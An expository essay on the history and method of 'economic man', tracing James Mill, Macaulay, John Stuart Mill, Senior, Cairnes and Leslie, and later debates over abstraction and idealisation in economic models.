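# Economic man and the utility maximiser: thinly specified agents in economics, decision theory and AI

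## What a thin agent is and where economic man came from

Economic man, or *homo economicus*, is a simplified person whom economists reason about in place of real people. He has a few stated motives and no other features. The English philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill described him in an 1836 essay. Later economists and decision theorists reduced him further, to a consistent set of preferences, and some writers on artificial intelligence now use that version to reason about machines.

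A thin agent helps with general questions, such as whether people work more hours or fewer when hourly pay rises by half. Nobody can answer that for a whole country by listing what each worker cares about. One is saving for a wedding, another likes the company at work, and a third has a bad back. Any general answer leaves out nearly all of this. Suppose we know only that a worker likes what money buys and dislikes work. At £10 an hour he earned £400 in 40 hours. At £15 he can earn the same in under 27 hours, which is a reason to work less. But each hour at home now costs him £15 instead of £10, which is a reason to work more. These two properties don't settle what he will do, but they show that it depends on how much he still wants more goods, compared with more rest, once he is better off. The choice of properties matters a good deal, because without the dislike of work he would work every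 waking hour at any wage.

This worker is a thin agent, meaning a model agent defined by a few motives or a few conditions on its preferences, with everything else left unspecified.

### Models, motives, preferences and utility

A model is a simplified description that someone reasons with in place of the thing itself, as a navigator uses a chart to plot a course. A motive is a standing reason for acting, such as hunger, fear of disgrace or the wish for money. A preference is thinner than a motive because it only ranks one option above another and includes no reason. Two people who would both rather work the early shift have the same preference, even if one wants the extra pay and the other wants to be home when school ends.

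Utility causes the most confusion, because nineteenth-century writers often meant pleasure or usefulness by it. In modern economics, as the philosopher Dan Hausman explains in *Philosophy of Economics*, it is only a way of recording a ranking. Economists assign each option a number, with higher numbers for the options the agent prefers. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 record this ranking, as would 30, 7 and 1. It therefore makes no sense to picture an agent as wanting utility. An agent "maximises utility" by taking the available option that it ranks highest. This doesn't imply selfishness, since a woman who would rather give her money away than keep it maximises her utility by giving it away.

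A model can fall short of the full truth in several ways. Abstraction leaves features, such as a worker's bad back, out of a description without denying that they exist. Idealisation gives the thing described a feature it does not have, such as perfect knowledge of every job on offer. Simplification, in the narrow sense, omits or alters something only to make the model easier to handle. Much of the long argument over economic man is about which of these an economist has done and whether it was justified.

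### James Mill, Macaulay and the essay of 1836

That argument began in politics. In 1820 James Mill, John Stuart's father and a close ally of the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, published an essay called "Government" in a supplement to the *Encyclopædia Britannica*. He tried to derive the right form of government from a few propositions about human nature. He starts, in the opening reprinted in Liberty Fund's *James Mill on Government Power*, from the premise that people must work for most of what they want. Mill argued that a stronger man will therefore take what a weaker man has, and that government exists to stop him. But kings and aristocrats are men too, so anyone who holds unchecked power will use it to plunder. He won't stop when he is rich, because he also wants other people's obedience, and that desire has no limit. Mixed constitutions fail too, because any two of the parties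 will combine to overpower the third. Mill's remedy was an assembly of representatives, elected often and by a wide suffrage.

His rulers are thin agents. They want wealth, power and the means to both, and he deduced the rest from those desires. He reasoned this way because experience seemed to him to give conflicting evidence. Absolute monarchy had been a scourge under Caligula, yet the Danes under their absolute king were as well governed as anyone in Europe.

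The Whig historian Thomas Babington Macaulay attacked James Mill's essay in the *Edinburgh Review* in March 1829, in an article included in his *Critical, Historical, and Miscellaneous Essays*. He began with Denmark, which contradicted Mill's theory. Macaulay argued that a theory needs correcting when a fact contradicts it, but that Mill had treated the contradiction as grounds for trusting his deduction. He also asked whether even one of the several hundred absolute princes who had reigned in Europe over two centuries had reduced his subjects to bare subsistence and perpetual terror, as Mill's deduction required.

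Macaulay's second objection was to how James Mill had constructed the agent. James Mill, he wrote, "has chosen to look only at one-half of human nature". People also want the good opinion of others, and James Mill had himself written, in an essay on jurisprudence, that hardly any pain compares with being despised. Macaulay used this to build a rival proof. Rulers avoid what gives them pain. The hatred of the people gives them pain, and whatever hurts the people excites that hatred. So no ruler will ever do anything that hurts the people. Macaulay did not believe this, but he wanted to show that an argument as good in form as James Mill's could reach the opposite conclusion. When two strong motives conflict, leaving one out largely determines the conclusion in advance.

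The same premises imply that James Mill's remedy, elected representatives, would also fail. Representatives are a small body with power over everyone else, so by those premises they would vote themselves in for life. Macaulay answered that fear of resistance and infamy restrains them. James Mill had left out this motive, which also restrains kings, though to a different degree.

The third objection, which has lasted longest, concerns the principle that people always act from self-interest. If a person's interest is whatever he turns out to want, the principle is true but useless, since it means only "that a man had rather do what he had rather do". If interest means something narrower, like money or power, the principle supports real conclusions but is false. Macaulay accused James Mill of winning assent to the first version and reasoning from the second. The objection also applies to later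 thin agents, since an agent who seeks wealth can be criticised as false and one defined only by having preferences can be criticised as empty.

James Mill answered Macaulay poorly. According to Liberty Matters' *Two James Mill Myths, Part II* (2014), he had fallen out with the editors of the *Westminster Review*, the natural place for a reply, and he responded only in 1835, in a book against another critic who had borrowed Macaulay's case. There he mostly repeated himself. His son thought he should have said that he had been writing an article for parliamentary reform, not a scientific treatise.

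The younger Mill eventually concluded that both his father and Macaulay were mistaken, according to *The Birth of Homo Œconomicus* (Bee and Desmarais-Tremblay, 2022), a history of the concept. Bee and Desmarais-Tremblay think he probably intended his essay "On the Definition of Political Economy; and on the Method of Investigation Proper ..." as a reply to Macaulay. Political economy was the older name for economics. Mill drafted the essay around 1830, partly rewrote it in 1833 and published it in the *London and Westminster Review* in 1836. In 1844 he reprinted it with four previously unpublished essays as *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy*.

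### Science and art

Mill distinguishes a science, which is a collection of truths in the indicative mood ("this happens"), from an art, which is a body of rules in the imperative ("do this"). The theory of projectiles is a science, and gunnery is the art that rests on it. Mill thought the common view of political economy as the study of how to make a nation rich confused the two. Rules for making a nation rich depend on political economy but are not part of it. The science itself studies what people do in pursuing wealth, so far as no other aim modifies it. Its agent wants wealth, and only a dislike of labour and a taste for present luxury hold him back.

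The distinction between science and art was not new. Bee and Desmarais-Tremblay find it in the first sentence of Bentham's *Manual of Political Economy*, which Mill had read and annotated with his father, although Bentham's own interest was in the art. In the essay, the distinction lets Mill work out what a pure wealth-seeker would do without recommending that anyone live like one. It also looks very close to the defence Mill had wanted from his father, whose "Government" presented advocacy in the manner of a science.

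Later economists found it harder to separate predicting choices from judging whether they are rational. They use the modern theory of choice to predict what people will do and, as Hausman observes, to set a standard for what it is rational to do. Both uses rely on the same axioms, so when someone violates them, it may show that the theory is wrong or that the person is being irrational.

### Reasoning *a priori* and *a posteriori*

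Mill then discusses the dispute between self-described practical men and the people they call theorists. His example is whether absolute kings will use their power for their subjects or against them, the question over which his father and Macaulay had quarrelled, though Mill names neither man. The practical men look at what particular despots did in history. The theorists draw on experience of human beings in general, including what each of us can observe in his own mind. They infer that a person in a despot's position will misuse his power, and they would hold to this even if no absolute king had ever lived.

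Mill calls the first method *a posteriori* and the second *a priori*. These labels can mislead modern readers, because philosophers commonly use "a priori" for knowledge that does not depend on experience at all, a sense Mill considers and sets aside. In his usage, a person reasons *a posteriori* when he requires experience of the very kind of case in dispute, and *a priori* when he argues from an assumed hypothesis to particular cases. Experience still supports the hypothesis, but it comes from a wider range of cases.

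For this reason Hausman describes the *a priori* method as an indirect form of induction, illustrating it with Mill's example of the tides. One first learns the law of gravitation from the planets, whose motions depend almost entirely on gravity, and then deduces the tides from that law and the positions of the moon and sun. The predictions will be inexact and sometimes far out, because coastlines, winds and much else also affect the water. A bad prediction of high tide at one harbour is therefore a reason to look for those other influences rather than to doubt the law of gravitation, which is supported by the evidence from the planets.

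Mill argued that we can seldom study society directly by experiment. To learn by comparison whether restrictions on trade make a country poorer, we would need two nations that differed in their trade policy but were alike in every other respect that affects wealth, and we are unlikely ever to find such a pair. But we can observe the separate causes, since human desires are familiar to us, and then reason about their joint effect. Mill called this the only way to discover truths in the social sciences. He gave specific experience a lesser but still indispensable role, which was to check predictions against events and so detect causes the theorist had overlooked.

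The analogy with gravity is weakest at the first step. Astronomers had a domain in which one force acted nearly alone, but there is no comparable place to observe the desire for wealth by itself. Mill relies heavily on each inquirer's introspection, with some allowance for how other people differ from the inquirer.

Macaulay had made fun of James Mill for writing like Euclid. Mill's son, John Stuart Mill, kept the comparison with geometry but used it to argue that the conclusions of political economy are true "in the abstract" and need correction before anyone applies them. A geometer defines a line as having length without breadth, though no geometer believes that anyone has ever drawn one. Political economists likewise assume a man who always gets the most wealth for the least labour and self-denial, and the younger Mill denies that any of them was ever so absurd as to think real people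 are like that.

This partly answers Macaulay's second objection. Mill confines the agent to those departments of life in which wealth is the main and acknowledged end. If that condition holds, the motives left out are the lesser ones, and dropping them does not reverse the conclusion as it did with kings. Whether it holds is a question of fact, and Hausman, who defends a modernised version of Mill's method, doubts that a small set of causes predominates in economic life. He also points out that Mill had to defend the theory of David Ricardo, the leading economist of the previous generation, who had predicted from a severely simplified model that rents would rise and profits fall until growth stopped. The data never fitted, and economists blamed "disturbing causes" for more than half a century. Mill's method allowed him to remain both an empiricist and a Ricardian. That doesn't make the method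 wrong, but it is a reason to ask how anyone would find out that a model of this sort had failed.

### How the agent got its name

Mill never wrote "economic man". The earliest English use that Bee and Desmarais-Tremblay report is in an 1874 book review in *The Nation* by the American economist Francis Amasa Walker. Walker complained mildly that Mill, in his later writings, did not keep to his own definition and let in other motives. In an 1883 textbook, Walker called Mill's scheme a skeleton on which the economist must put flesh and blood.

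The Latin name came from a less friendly critic, the French Catholic economist Claudio Jannet. He wrote in 1878 that English political economy had eliminated family, custom, attachment to place and benevolence, and that its *homo economicus*, like Rousseau's natural man, had never existed. The first economist to use the name approvingly was the Italian Maffeo Pantaleoni, in his *Principii di economia pura* of 1889. Historians used to date the expression to 1906 and credit it to another Italian, Vilfredo Pareto. Bee and Desmarais-Tremblay concede that the first use may never be certain. Pareto asked Pantaleoni in 1891 who had first considered the *homo œconomicus*, and no answer survives.

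Because critics did so much of the naming, economic man acquired traits that Mill had not given him, especially selfishness. In 1877 the German reformer Adolf Held attacked the English school for assuming that egoism alone governs economic action. Mill had assumed that people desire wealth, but made no claim about what they want it for. The Cambridge economist Alfred Marshall later remarked that economic man saves chiefly for others, especially his family.

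Jannet's taunt does not apply to Mill either, since Mill had said in 1836 that no such person exists. It does apply to Pantaleoni, who defined the agent as a seeker of the greatest result for the least means and thought him real, or about to become so. Pantaleoni's reason was that natural selection would weed out people who behaved otherwise, including hermits and many altruists. Pareto, who later defined the agent by his choices alone, wrote to Pantaleoni in 1891 that no such creature exists in nature.

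## Choosing the motives: wealth, dislike of labour and present luxury

Mill chose the motives of his thinly specified agent in a few lines of his 1836 essay. According to Bee and Desmarais-Tremblay, economists referred to those lines in debates about method for the next seventy years. Mill's agent desires wealth and can judge which means will best obtain it. Its only other motives are a dislike of labour and a taste for present luxury, which Mill called counter-motives because they always oppose the desire for wealth.

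### What the definition contains

Mill used a definition of wealth that includes, besides money, anything useful or agreeable that people cannot get in unlimited quantity without labour. A loaf, a house and a piano are wealth, but sunlight is not. The agent prefers more wealth to less unless one of the counter-motives holds him back.

The agent must also be able to compare means, because a desire alone does not lead to any particular behaviour. A farm labourer who wants higher wages will not move to the next county for them unless he knows what farmers there pay. Mill does not make the agent all-knowing, and later in the essay the agent does the best he can "in the existing state of knowledge". But Mill noticed how heavily economists relied on this ability to compare means. Once they had shown that a labourer could obviously earn higher wages, or a capitalist larger profits, by acting in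 a certain way, they assumed that he would act that way.

In an 1876 article, the Irish economist T. E. Cliffe Leslie, who wanted to rebuild economics on history, argued that economists took far too much for granted when they held that profits in different trades tend towards equality because capital leaves the trades that pay badly. Investors can only follow the best return if they know where it is. Leslie quoted a philosopher's list of what a calico manufacturer has to find out before buying more raw cotton. It includes the stocks of calico at home and abroad, what rival manufacturers are buying, the state of speculation at Liverpool, the coming crops in America, India and Egypt, the prices of other textiles and the rate of discount. Someone choosing between trades would need to know as much about each of them. Mill had claimed only that bankers, by lending to the more profitable trades,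 even out the expectation of profit. Leslie doubted that bankers could judge even that, and pointed to their dealings with Overend and Gurney, a London finance house that had collapsed in 1866.

This doesn't show that people are poor judges of means in general. A weaver can usually tell which of two local employers pays better, and Leslie accepted that the economists' assumption was close to the truth in the settled, local trades Adam Smith had limited it to. The assumption becomes less safe as markets grow larger and more changeable.

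Of the two counter-motives, dislike of labour limits how much the agent produces, and the desire for present luxury limits how much of it he saves. Suppose a weaver earns £60 a year and can live on £40. If he cared only for wealth, he would put the whole £20 towards a second loom and do the same with a larger surplus the next year. A taste for luxury makes him spend some of the £20 on a good coat and beef on Sundays. An economist who left this taste out would predict that capital grows as fast as bare subsistence allows.

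### The rule for admitting a motive

Mill singles out the dislike of labour and the desire for present luxury because other desires conflict with the pursuit of wealth only occasionally, whereas these two "accompany it always as a drag, or impediment". Family pride may stop a farmer from selling his grandfather's land, but it does not affect the price he asks for his wheat. Growing the wheat always takes work, and keeping the proceeds always means not spending them. Mill says little more in defence of the claim, but it nearly follows from his definition of wealth, because whatever people can get freely without labour is not wealth, and nobody can accumulate wealth without putting off the enjoyment of it.

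John Stuart Mill chooses motives by how regularly they oppose the desire for wealth, regardless of their strength. He therefore leaves out patriotism, though it can be overwhelming when it operates. He also confines the agent to activities whose main and acknowledged end is wealth. Without that restriction, leaving out such a strong motive would be reckless after Macaulay's attack on James Mill. The restriction admits a merchant buying sugar but excludes a father dividing his estate among his children. The younger Mill doubts that anyone ever acts from the desire for wealth alone, even in business. The economist treats the main end as if it were the only one because this hypothesis is the nearest to the truth among equally simple ones, and he corrects for other motives afterwards.

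Mill's rule applies only to motives that oppose the desire for wealth. He also leaves out motives that support it. He grants that people establish property, pass laws against theft and adopt money and credit for several reasons, yet the economist treats all of these as results of the desire for wealth. The omission does little harm to predictions as long as the motives favour the same actions. It could mislead someone who asked what would happen if people came to care less about wealth, because fear of violence or a sense of justice might keep the laws against theft in place.

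Mill makes an exception for population. His rule would exclude the desires that lead people to have children, because they do not constantly hinder the pursuit of wealth. But an economist who ignored them would be badly mistaken about wages. Thomas Malthus had argued that people tend to multiply faster than their supply of food. On his theory, better-paid labourers raise more children, who eventually compete for work and bring wages down again. Mill therefore includes the principle of population in the theory itself, as one of a few corrections striking enough to belong there. He admits that this departs somewhat from strict scientific arrangement, and says that economists do it "for the sake of practical utility". He adds that a writer who wants his book to be useful will naturally include other practical modifications.

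A motive can enter Mill's economics because it always opposes the desire for wealth, or because the conclusions would be too inaccurate without it. He does not say how large an error must be to justify including a motive, which leaves much to the economist's judgement.

### Senior's self-evident truth and Mill's hypothesis

Nassau Senior, who taught political economy at Oxford, had already chosen almost the same motive in an introductory lecture of 1826. In the lecture, which Bee and Desmarais-Tremblay quote, he rested the theoretical part of the subject on a few propositions he considered self-evident, including that everyone wants as much wealth as possible for as little sacrifice as possible. Senior thought that people could confirm this by examining their own consciousness. He compared its place in political economy to that of gravitation in physics and, in a passage that Leslie reproduces,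 called it "the ultimate fact beyond which reasoning cannot go".

Mill claimed much less than Senior. He wrote that economists reason from assumed premises, which "might be totally without foundation in fact". But he called reasoning from circumstances unlike any real ones "mere trifling", and wrote that the assumption should differ from the truth only as a part differs from the whole. Like Senior, he also relied on introspection. Both men believed that the desire for wealth was real and familiar, so they disagreed less than the words "self-evident" and "hypothesis" suggest. Senior presented this desire as a truth about everyone, while Mill presented it as one part of human motivation that the economist deliberately treats as the whole.

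This matters when the facts don't fit. Suppose the men of one town refuse better-paid work in the next. A follower of Mill can say that some other motive outweighed the desire for wealth and that the model needs correcting in this case. A follower of Senior, whose premise is meant to hold for everyone, has to find a sacrifice large enough to explain the refusal. If he counts leaving one's friends as a sacrifice, and then anything else that might keep a man at home, no refusal could contradict his premise. Macaulay had accused James Mill of falling back on an equally empty principle.

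Senior seems to have seen part of the difficulty. *Homo Economicus and Homo Stramineus* (Hudík, 2015), a history of the concept, quotes Senior's more careful version, that every person has some unsatisfied desires which he believes additional wealth would gratify. This is very hard to deny, but it is also weaker, since it does not imply that the wish for more wealth will prevail over anything else a person cares about. An economist needs the stronger claim to predict what people will do, and introspection does not make it obvious.

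John Elliot Cairnes, another Irish economist, restated Mill's method in the 1850s but claimed more certainty for its premises. In *The Character and Logical Method of Political Economy* he treats certain principles of the mind and certain physical conditions as "ultimate facts", whose own causes the economist need not trace. There are too many to list, but he argues that a few are easy to establish and affect the production and distribution of wealth so much that the economist can safely deduce the laws of wealth from them. He puts the desire for physical well-being first. This motive is more basic than Mill's desire for wealth, because it explains why people want at least some kinds of wealth.

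Cairnes thus agreed with Senior that the premises are facts, and with Mill that they are only a selection from the facts. *Cairnes's Logical Method of Political Economy*, an 1876 notice in the journal *Mind*, reports that he regarded choosing suitable premises as part of the economist's real work, along with reasoning from them. The reviewer calls this selection "divinitory", a kind of inspired guessing. The word is odd for the foundation of a deductive science but probably fair, because neither Cairnes's notion of paramount importance nor Mill's notion of practical utility comes with a procedure for applying it.

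### How thin is Mill's agent?

Persky (1995), in *The Ethology of Homo Economicus*, argues that Mill's economic man has a richer psychology than the obsession with money that critics often attributed to him. He wants leisure, luxury and sexual relations as well as wealth, and Persky argues that these desires were central to Mill's comparisons of economic institutions. Persky still values Mill's use of only a few motives, and thinks that people who want to add more should consider it carefully.

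The 1836 rule supports most of Persky's list. Wanting leisure is much the same as disliking labour, and the taste for luxury is named in the rule. Support for sexual desire is weaker, because it enters only with the principle of population, which Mill treats as a correction. The number of desires in the agent therefore depends on whether one counts those the rule admits or those Mill used when he wrote about wages and population. Persky's four are a good description of the agent Mill used in practice.

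Scholars have long disagreed about whether Mill thought the desire for wealth was universal. The historians Abraham Hirsch and Neil De Marchi read him as treating it as a causal law of human nature that holds everywhere. Samuel Hollander and Sandra Peart replied that he thought it a generalisation about the Britain and America of his day. *J.S. Mill and the Universality of the "Desire of Wealth"* (Gillig 2017) argues that the two sides disagreed because they relied on different texts, and that Mill had changed his mind between them. Hirsch and De Marchi drew on the essay of 1836, while Hollander and Peart drew mostly on later works.

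Gillig finds the change beginning in Mill's *System of Logic* of 1843. There Mill proposed a science of how circumstances form character, which he called ethology. Its universal laws would produce different characters in different circumstances. He complained that English economists tacitly relied on habits found only in Great Britain and the United States. It seldom occurred to them that a man selling goods over a counter might care more about his ease or his vanity than about his takings. On the Continent, Mill wrote, quite small motives often outweighed the desire for money, even in dealings whose direct object was money. This is awkward for his 1836 restriction to activities whose acknowledged end is wealth. Shopkeeping is clearly such an activity, yet Mill now said that in much of Europe other motives often prevailed in it.

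In the *Principles of Political Economy* of 1848, Mill gave competition much of the role he had earlier given to the desire for wealth. A desire for gain affects prices only if law and custom leave people free to ask what they can get. Mill wrote that political economy could claim to be a science only through competition, which he described as fairly recent. Gillig finds the phrase "desire of wealth" only once in the book's thousand or so pages, along with a few near equivalents.

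Custom weakened the motive further, since it could govern prices even where nothing prevented competition. Mill's examples include booksellers' prices, professional fees and most shop prices outside the large cities. He also came to believe that most British workers would earn less if their employers took full advantage of competition, a remark that Gillig traces to a later edition. From 1852 Mill wrote that competition had to be "free and active" before the cost of production would settle prices. Gillig notes that the words "and active" were new in the 1852 edition, and takes "free" to mean that the law allows people to compete and "active" to mean that they do.

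The evidence that Mill came to rely on the agent less is strong, but it is less clear that he ever withdrew the original definition. He copied the central passage of the essay into the *Logic*, and in 1844 he reprinted the essay almost unaltered. Gillig acknowledges both facts and suspects that Mill hardly noticed the contradiction. The contradiction may also be smaller than Gillig supposes, because Mill says in the essay itself that its premises are not universally in accordance with fact. On that reading, Mill always regarded the wealth-seeker as a hypothesis and changed only his estimate of how much of economic life it covered. Either way, anyone using Mill's agent has to check, for each trade and country, whether wealth is the main motive and whether people are free to act on it.

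### Why consumption has no laws

Mill's agent wants luxuries, but the model does not specify which ones. Earlier writers had defined political economy as the science of the production, distribution and consumption of wealth, but Mill removed consumption from the definition. He said in a note that he knew of no laws of consumption that could form a separate science, because they could only be "the laws of human enjoyment". He thought economists discussed consumption only to find out how it affected production and distribution, as when they asked who really pays a tax.

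Villeneuve (2023), in *John Stuart Mill and the art of consumption*, explains this through Mill's distinction between productive and unproductive consumption. People consume productively when they use something up to make something else, as a baker uses flour. Mill also counted a worker's necessary food as productive consumption, since it keeps him fit for work. People consume unproductively when they use something up for enjoyment, and Mill's examples are gold lace, pineapples and champagne. Because Mill thought of wealth as something that can be stored, and enjoyment cannot be stored, he called a musician's performance unproductive labour but the making of the instrument productive. On this view, unproductive consumption reduces a nation's wealth even when it does people good.

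Mill still thought enjoyment important. He wrote in another essay that people produce for the sake of enjoyment and would not bother without the desire for it. Villeneuve concludes that Mill assigned unproductive consumption to art rather than science. Managing a household is one of Mill's arts, and its end is comfort and enjoyment. Villeneuve's conclusion is partly inference, since Mill never set out an art of consumption. Other historians explain the omission by his attachment to Ricardo's theory that costs of production determine value. The explanations are compatible, since an economist who thinks costs determine prices has little need to know why people like what they buy.

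Mill needed the taste for luxury only for its effect on saving, so he could include it in the agent and still deny that consumption has laws. That the weaver spends £8 of his surplus matters much more to the growth of capital than whether he spends it on beef or gin. Hudík makes a similar point about the classical economists generally, who were interested in how the consumer earned his income but not in how he divided it among goods. Leslie and the economist William Stanley Jevons both thought this a serious gap.

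### Leslie's objection

Leslie's deeper complaint was that there is no single desire for wealth. In his 1862 essay *The Love of Money*, he asked what people want when they want a pound. A navvy, one of the labourers who dug the canals and railways, wants beer and tobacco, and his mother wants tea and sugar. Others want books, horses, a wife or a seat in the country, and an enslaved person in Brazil wants money to buy his freedom. These desires resemble each other only in that money will satisfy them. Leslie argued that people begin to think of them as one thing because they have given them one name. He also accused moralists of this mistake, because when they denounced the love of money they denounced the love of cleanliness and knowledge along with avarice.

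The differences have economic effects. Leslie attributed the taste for jewels among wealthy men in the East partly to centuries of insecurity, which had taught people to prefer wealth they could hide or carry away. A rich Englishman with a bank account had no such reason to buy jewels, and the bank lent his savings to others. The desire for wealth also does not always make people work. In the 1876 article, Leslie observed that a medieval robber baron and the merchant he tortured may have had the same motives. Something besides motive, such as secure property, must then explain why one traded and the other stole.

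Leslie also asked by what principle economists could admit two counter-motives, dislike of labour and desire for present luxury, and exclude the rest. Mill had admitted these two because they always hold back the pursuit of wealth, but Leslie denied that they only hold it back. He argued that most English workers exerted themselves in order to buy things for immediate enjoyment, and that dislike of labour had produced many labour-saving inventions, including an improvement to the steam engine that Adam Smith attributed to a boy who wanted less to do. He added that the love of distinction, which Mill's rule leaves out, can lead people either to make a fortune or to spend one.

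Mill can fairly reply to the objection about labour that his agent seeks the most wealth for the least labour, so we should expect him to invent ways of saving trouble. Luxury is harder to separate from the desire for wealth. A weaver may work late because he wants a silk waistcoat, and then buy the waistcoat instead of saving for a loom. Mill's definition covers both the earning and the spending, but the same desire for luxury causes both, so the economist can't weaken it as a counter-motive and leave the desire for wealth unchanged. If the weaver stopped caring about waistcoats, he might save more of his wages, or he might go home earlier.

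The best answer to the main objection is that people can share a motive while pursuing different things. Senior had already described money as "abstract wealth", in a passage Hudík quotes. People want power, distinction, leisure or the good of their friends, and because money helps with all of these, nearly everyone wants it. On this view the desire for wealth is a desire for purchasing power, as the Cambridge economist John Neville Keynes later put it. Hudík thinks Mill overlooked this, but Villeneuve quotes the 1836 essay "Civilization", in which Mill calls wealth the most accessible means for most people to gratify all their other desires. If two employers offer the navvy and his mother the same work at different wages, both will take the higher wage, and the economist doesn't need to know what either will buy.

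Leslie had conceded nearly as much in 1862. He wrote that everybody loves money for some purpose or other, and that economists derive the laws of prices, wages, profits and rent from this. Hudík says that Leslie believed he was refuting economic man. That fits Leslie's 1876 article, which calls the economists' theory illusory, better than his 1862 essay, where he said only that the general motive could not explain everything.

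The reply works as long as people value one pound's worth of wealth as much as any other. It cannot explain what a nation produces, or why prices change when tastes do. Leslie remarked that diamonds would lose almost all their value if women became as indifferent to them as Englishmen already were. The reply can fail even for investors. In both England and France, the love of land had raised its price out of proportion to the income it yielded, so a buyer who wanted only purchasing power would have invested elsewhere.

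## Deciding what may be left out: abstraction, idealisation and simplification

An economist who reasons from people's desire for wealth has to justify ignoring everything else about them. Mill justified this by comparing economic man with Euclid's line, which has length but no breadth. He thought readers were less likely to forget an assumption if the author stated it, and he regretted that no treatise on political economy opened with its definition of man, as Euclid's *Elements* opens with the definition of a line.

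### The comparison with geometry

Mill called the conclusions of political economy true "in the abstract", meaning that they hold under suppositions that include only the causes common to a whole class of cases. They would be true without qualification only in an imaginary case, but he didn't think this made them useless. A surveyor who measures two angles of a triangular field and deduces the third will be slightly wrong if the hedges are a little crooked, but that is no reason to stop using Euclidean geometry.

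One of Mill's reasons for leaving things out is that no two cases are exactly alike, so any general rule must ignore some circumstances. This is true, but it would excuse ignoring anything, so he needs his condition that the assumption differ from the truth only "as a part differs from the whole". Economists who meet this condition can add or subtract the effects of what they left out, and so reach a conclusion that is true of an actual case.

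An assumption can be convenient without meeting Mill's condition, which is a claim about the people being studied and could be false. Suppose an economist who wants to predict wages assumes that every labourer picks an employer by tossing a coin. This makes the arithmetic easy, but tossing coins plays no part in how labourers choose, so the economist can't improve the assumption by adding other motives and has to discard it. If he assumes instead that labourers want higher wages, which they do, he has one real cause and can keep it when he adds others.

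The comparison with geometry doesn't quite fit the condition, because Euclid denies that a line has breadth, which is false of every line anyone has drawn. A definition that simply left breadth out would describe a line as something with length, which is true of any chalk mark. Mill uses the word "abstraction" both for leaving a feature out and for denying it, though these are different operations.

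### Omitting true predicates and adding false ones

The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished abstraction from idealisation in 1987, in reply to complaints that theories of justice were too abstract to apply to anyone. Favara's *Abstraction and Idealization* explains the distinction by starting with a true description of someone, made up of many predicates. To abstract, O'Neill says, is to bracket some of these predicates and reason from the rest, which are still true. To idealise is to add a false predicate. A theorist can invent one, for example by describing everybody as perfectly rational, or can take something true of a few people, such as an IQ of 200, and extend it to everyone. O'Neill thought that all reasoning requires abstraction, and that the critics were really objecting to idealisation.

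Favara rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that the distinction collapses because omitting a predicate amounts to denying it. Omitting a predicate makes a description apply to more people, whereas denying it rules some people out. "Wants money" is true of a baker whether or not he loves his children, but "wants only money" is false of him if he does.

Mill both abstracts and idealises, sometimes within a few lines. When he writes that political economy is concerned with man "solely as a being who desires to possess wealth", he is abstracting, because he limits what the economist studies. He leaves out a man's affection for his brother without denying that it exists. Soon afterwards he writes that political economy considers mankind "as occupied solely in acquiring and consuming wealth". This is idealisation, because "solely" now describes people as having a single aim. He also idealises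 when he has the economist treat the main end of business as if it were the only end.

Mill's agent also prefers more wealth to less "in all cases", apart from the two counter-motives. Anyone who has turned down better pay to stay near a sick parent is an exception. Mill takes a preference that many people have on most occasions and attributes it to everyone on every occasion, which is the second of O'Neill's ways of idealising.

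Mill's treatment of judgement is more mixed. Nearly everybody is "capable of judging" which means will bring more wealth, at least in simple cases. But in the passage about Euclid the agent "invariably" does what will bring him the most, so he never makes a mistake. Mill softens this by limiting him to the existing state of knowledge. The agent can be ignorant of a mine that nobody has discovered, but he can't miscalculate or overlook a better wage that his neighbours know about.

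Mill had to build idealisations as well as omissions into economic man, because omissions alone would have given him no predictions. Suppose all we know about a ploughman is that he wants higher wages. We can't infer that he will take a better-paid job in the next county, because he might prefer to stay near his brother. To conclude that he will go, the economist has to add that nothing else outweighs the wages. The abstract description was true of real ploughmen, but with this idealisation added it no longer fits any of them exactly.

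### Suppositions and assertions

Mill can reply that he is asking what the desire for wealth would make people do if no other desire interfered, not asserting that they care only about wealth. An answer to that question can be true even though other desires always interfere, just as it can be true that a bridge would last two hundred years if nobody drove on it.

Mäki (2020), in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, defends idealisations in general along these lines. He describes them as deliberate falsehoods, usually involving perfection or an extreme value such as zero friction or an infinite population. They differ from mistakes, lies and hypotheses because everyone knows from the start that they are false, whereas a scientist would withdraw any of the others on finding it false. Mäki compares idealisations to the controls in an experiment. A botanist testing a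 fertiliser gives all the plants the same light and water, and a theorist sets other influences to zero on paper, which Mäki calls isolating a factor. On his reading, Mill isolates the pursuit of wealth, together with its two counter-motives, by implicitly giving every other motive zero strength. Mäki therefore thinks O'Neill is wrong to treat idealisations as false statements about people.

Gibbard and Varian (1978), in *Economic Models*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They call a model a story with a specified structure. The economic theory of the firm refers to prices and profits, but it does not specify which firms it is about. Its statements are neither true nor false, and we cannot ask how close they come to the truth, until somebody applies them to an actual firm such as General Motors.

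This clears Mill of believing that people are as simple as his agent. It doesn't show that the agent can teach us anything about ploughmen. To learn about ploughmen, an economist has to assert something, and Mäki lists four things that someone who uses an idealisation might be asserting. His example is a model of a country without foreign trade, but the list fits economic man just as well:

- Negligibility: other motives exist, but they are too weak to matter for the purpose in hand.
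- Applicability: the model applies only where other motives are absent or that weak.
- Tractability: ignoring other motives makes the reasoning easier.
- Early step: a later version of the model will bring other motives in.

All four can be true of people who have plenty of other motives. Mäki reads Mill as claiming that other motives are negligible in economic life. Mill does limit where the model applies, but he also says that the economist must correct for other impulses wherever they interfere, which would be unnecessary if they were negligible. His account seems more like an early step. This matters when a prediction fails, because the failure counts against the model if the omitted motives are supposed to be negligible, but may only show that it is time to add them if the model is an early step.

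An economist who leaves something out only to make the model tractable has made a simplification in the narrow sense. Tractability is a reason to work with the model, but he doesn't yet have a reason to believe what it implies about ploughmen.

O'Neill's position is closer to Mäki's than their disagreement suggests. Favara notes that O'Neill accepted idealisation in theoretical reasoning, including frictionless motion in physics and models of rational choice in economics. She objected to it in practical reasoning about what people should do. Mill separated science from art for much the same reason. An economist may suppose that labourers always move to where wages are highest, to work out what would happen to wages. But a minister who cuts off relief to a depressed town because its labourers will move is wrongly treating that supposition as a fact.

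Favara also objects to O'Neill that truth is not enough. Any person fits an endless number of true descriptions, and avoiding false ones doesn't help us choose among them. She borrows the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between a description of a thing and a good description to give. The average height of adults is a fact, but it has no place in a theory of justice. Macaulay's quarrel with James Mill shows how an abstraction can mislead even when it is entirely true. Mill was right that kings want wealth and power, but he went wrong by leaving out that they also want to be liked.

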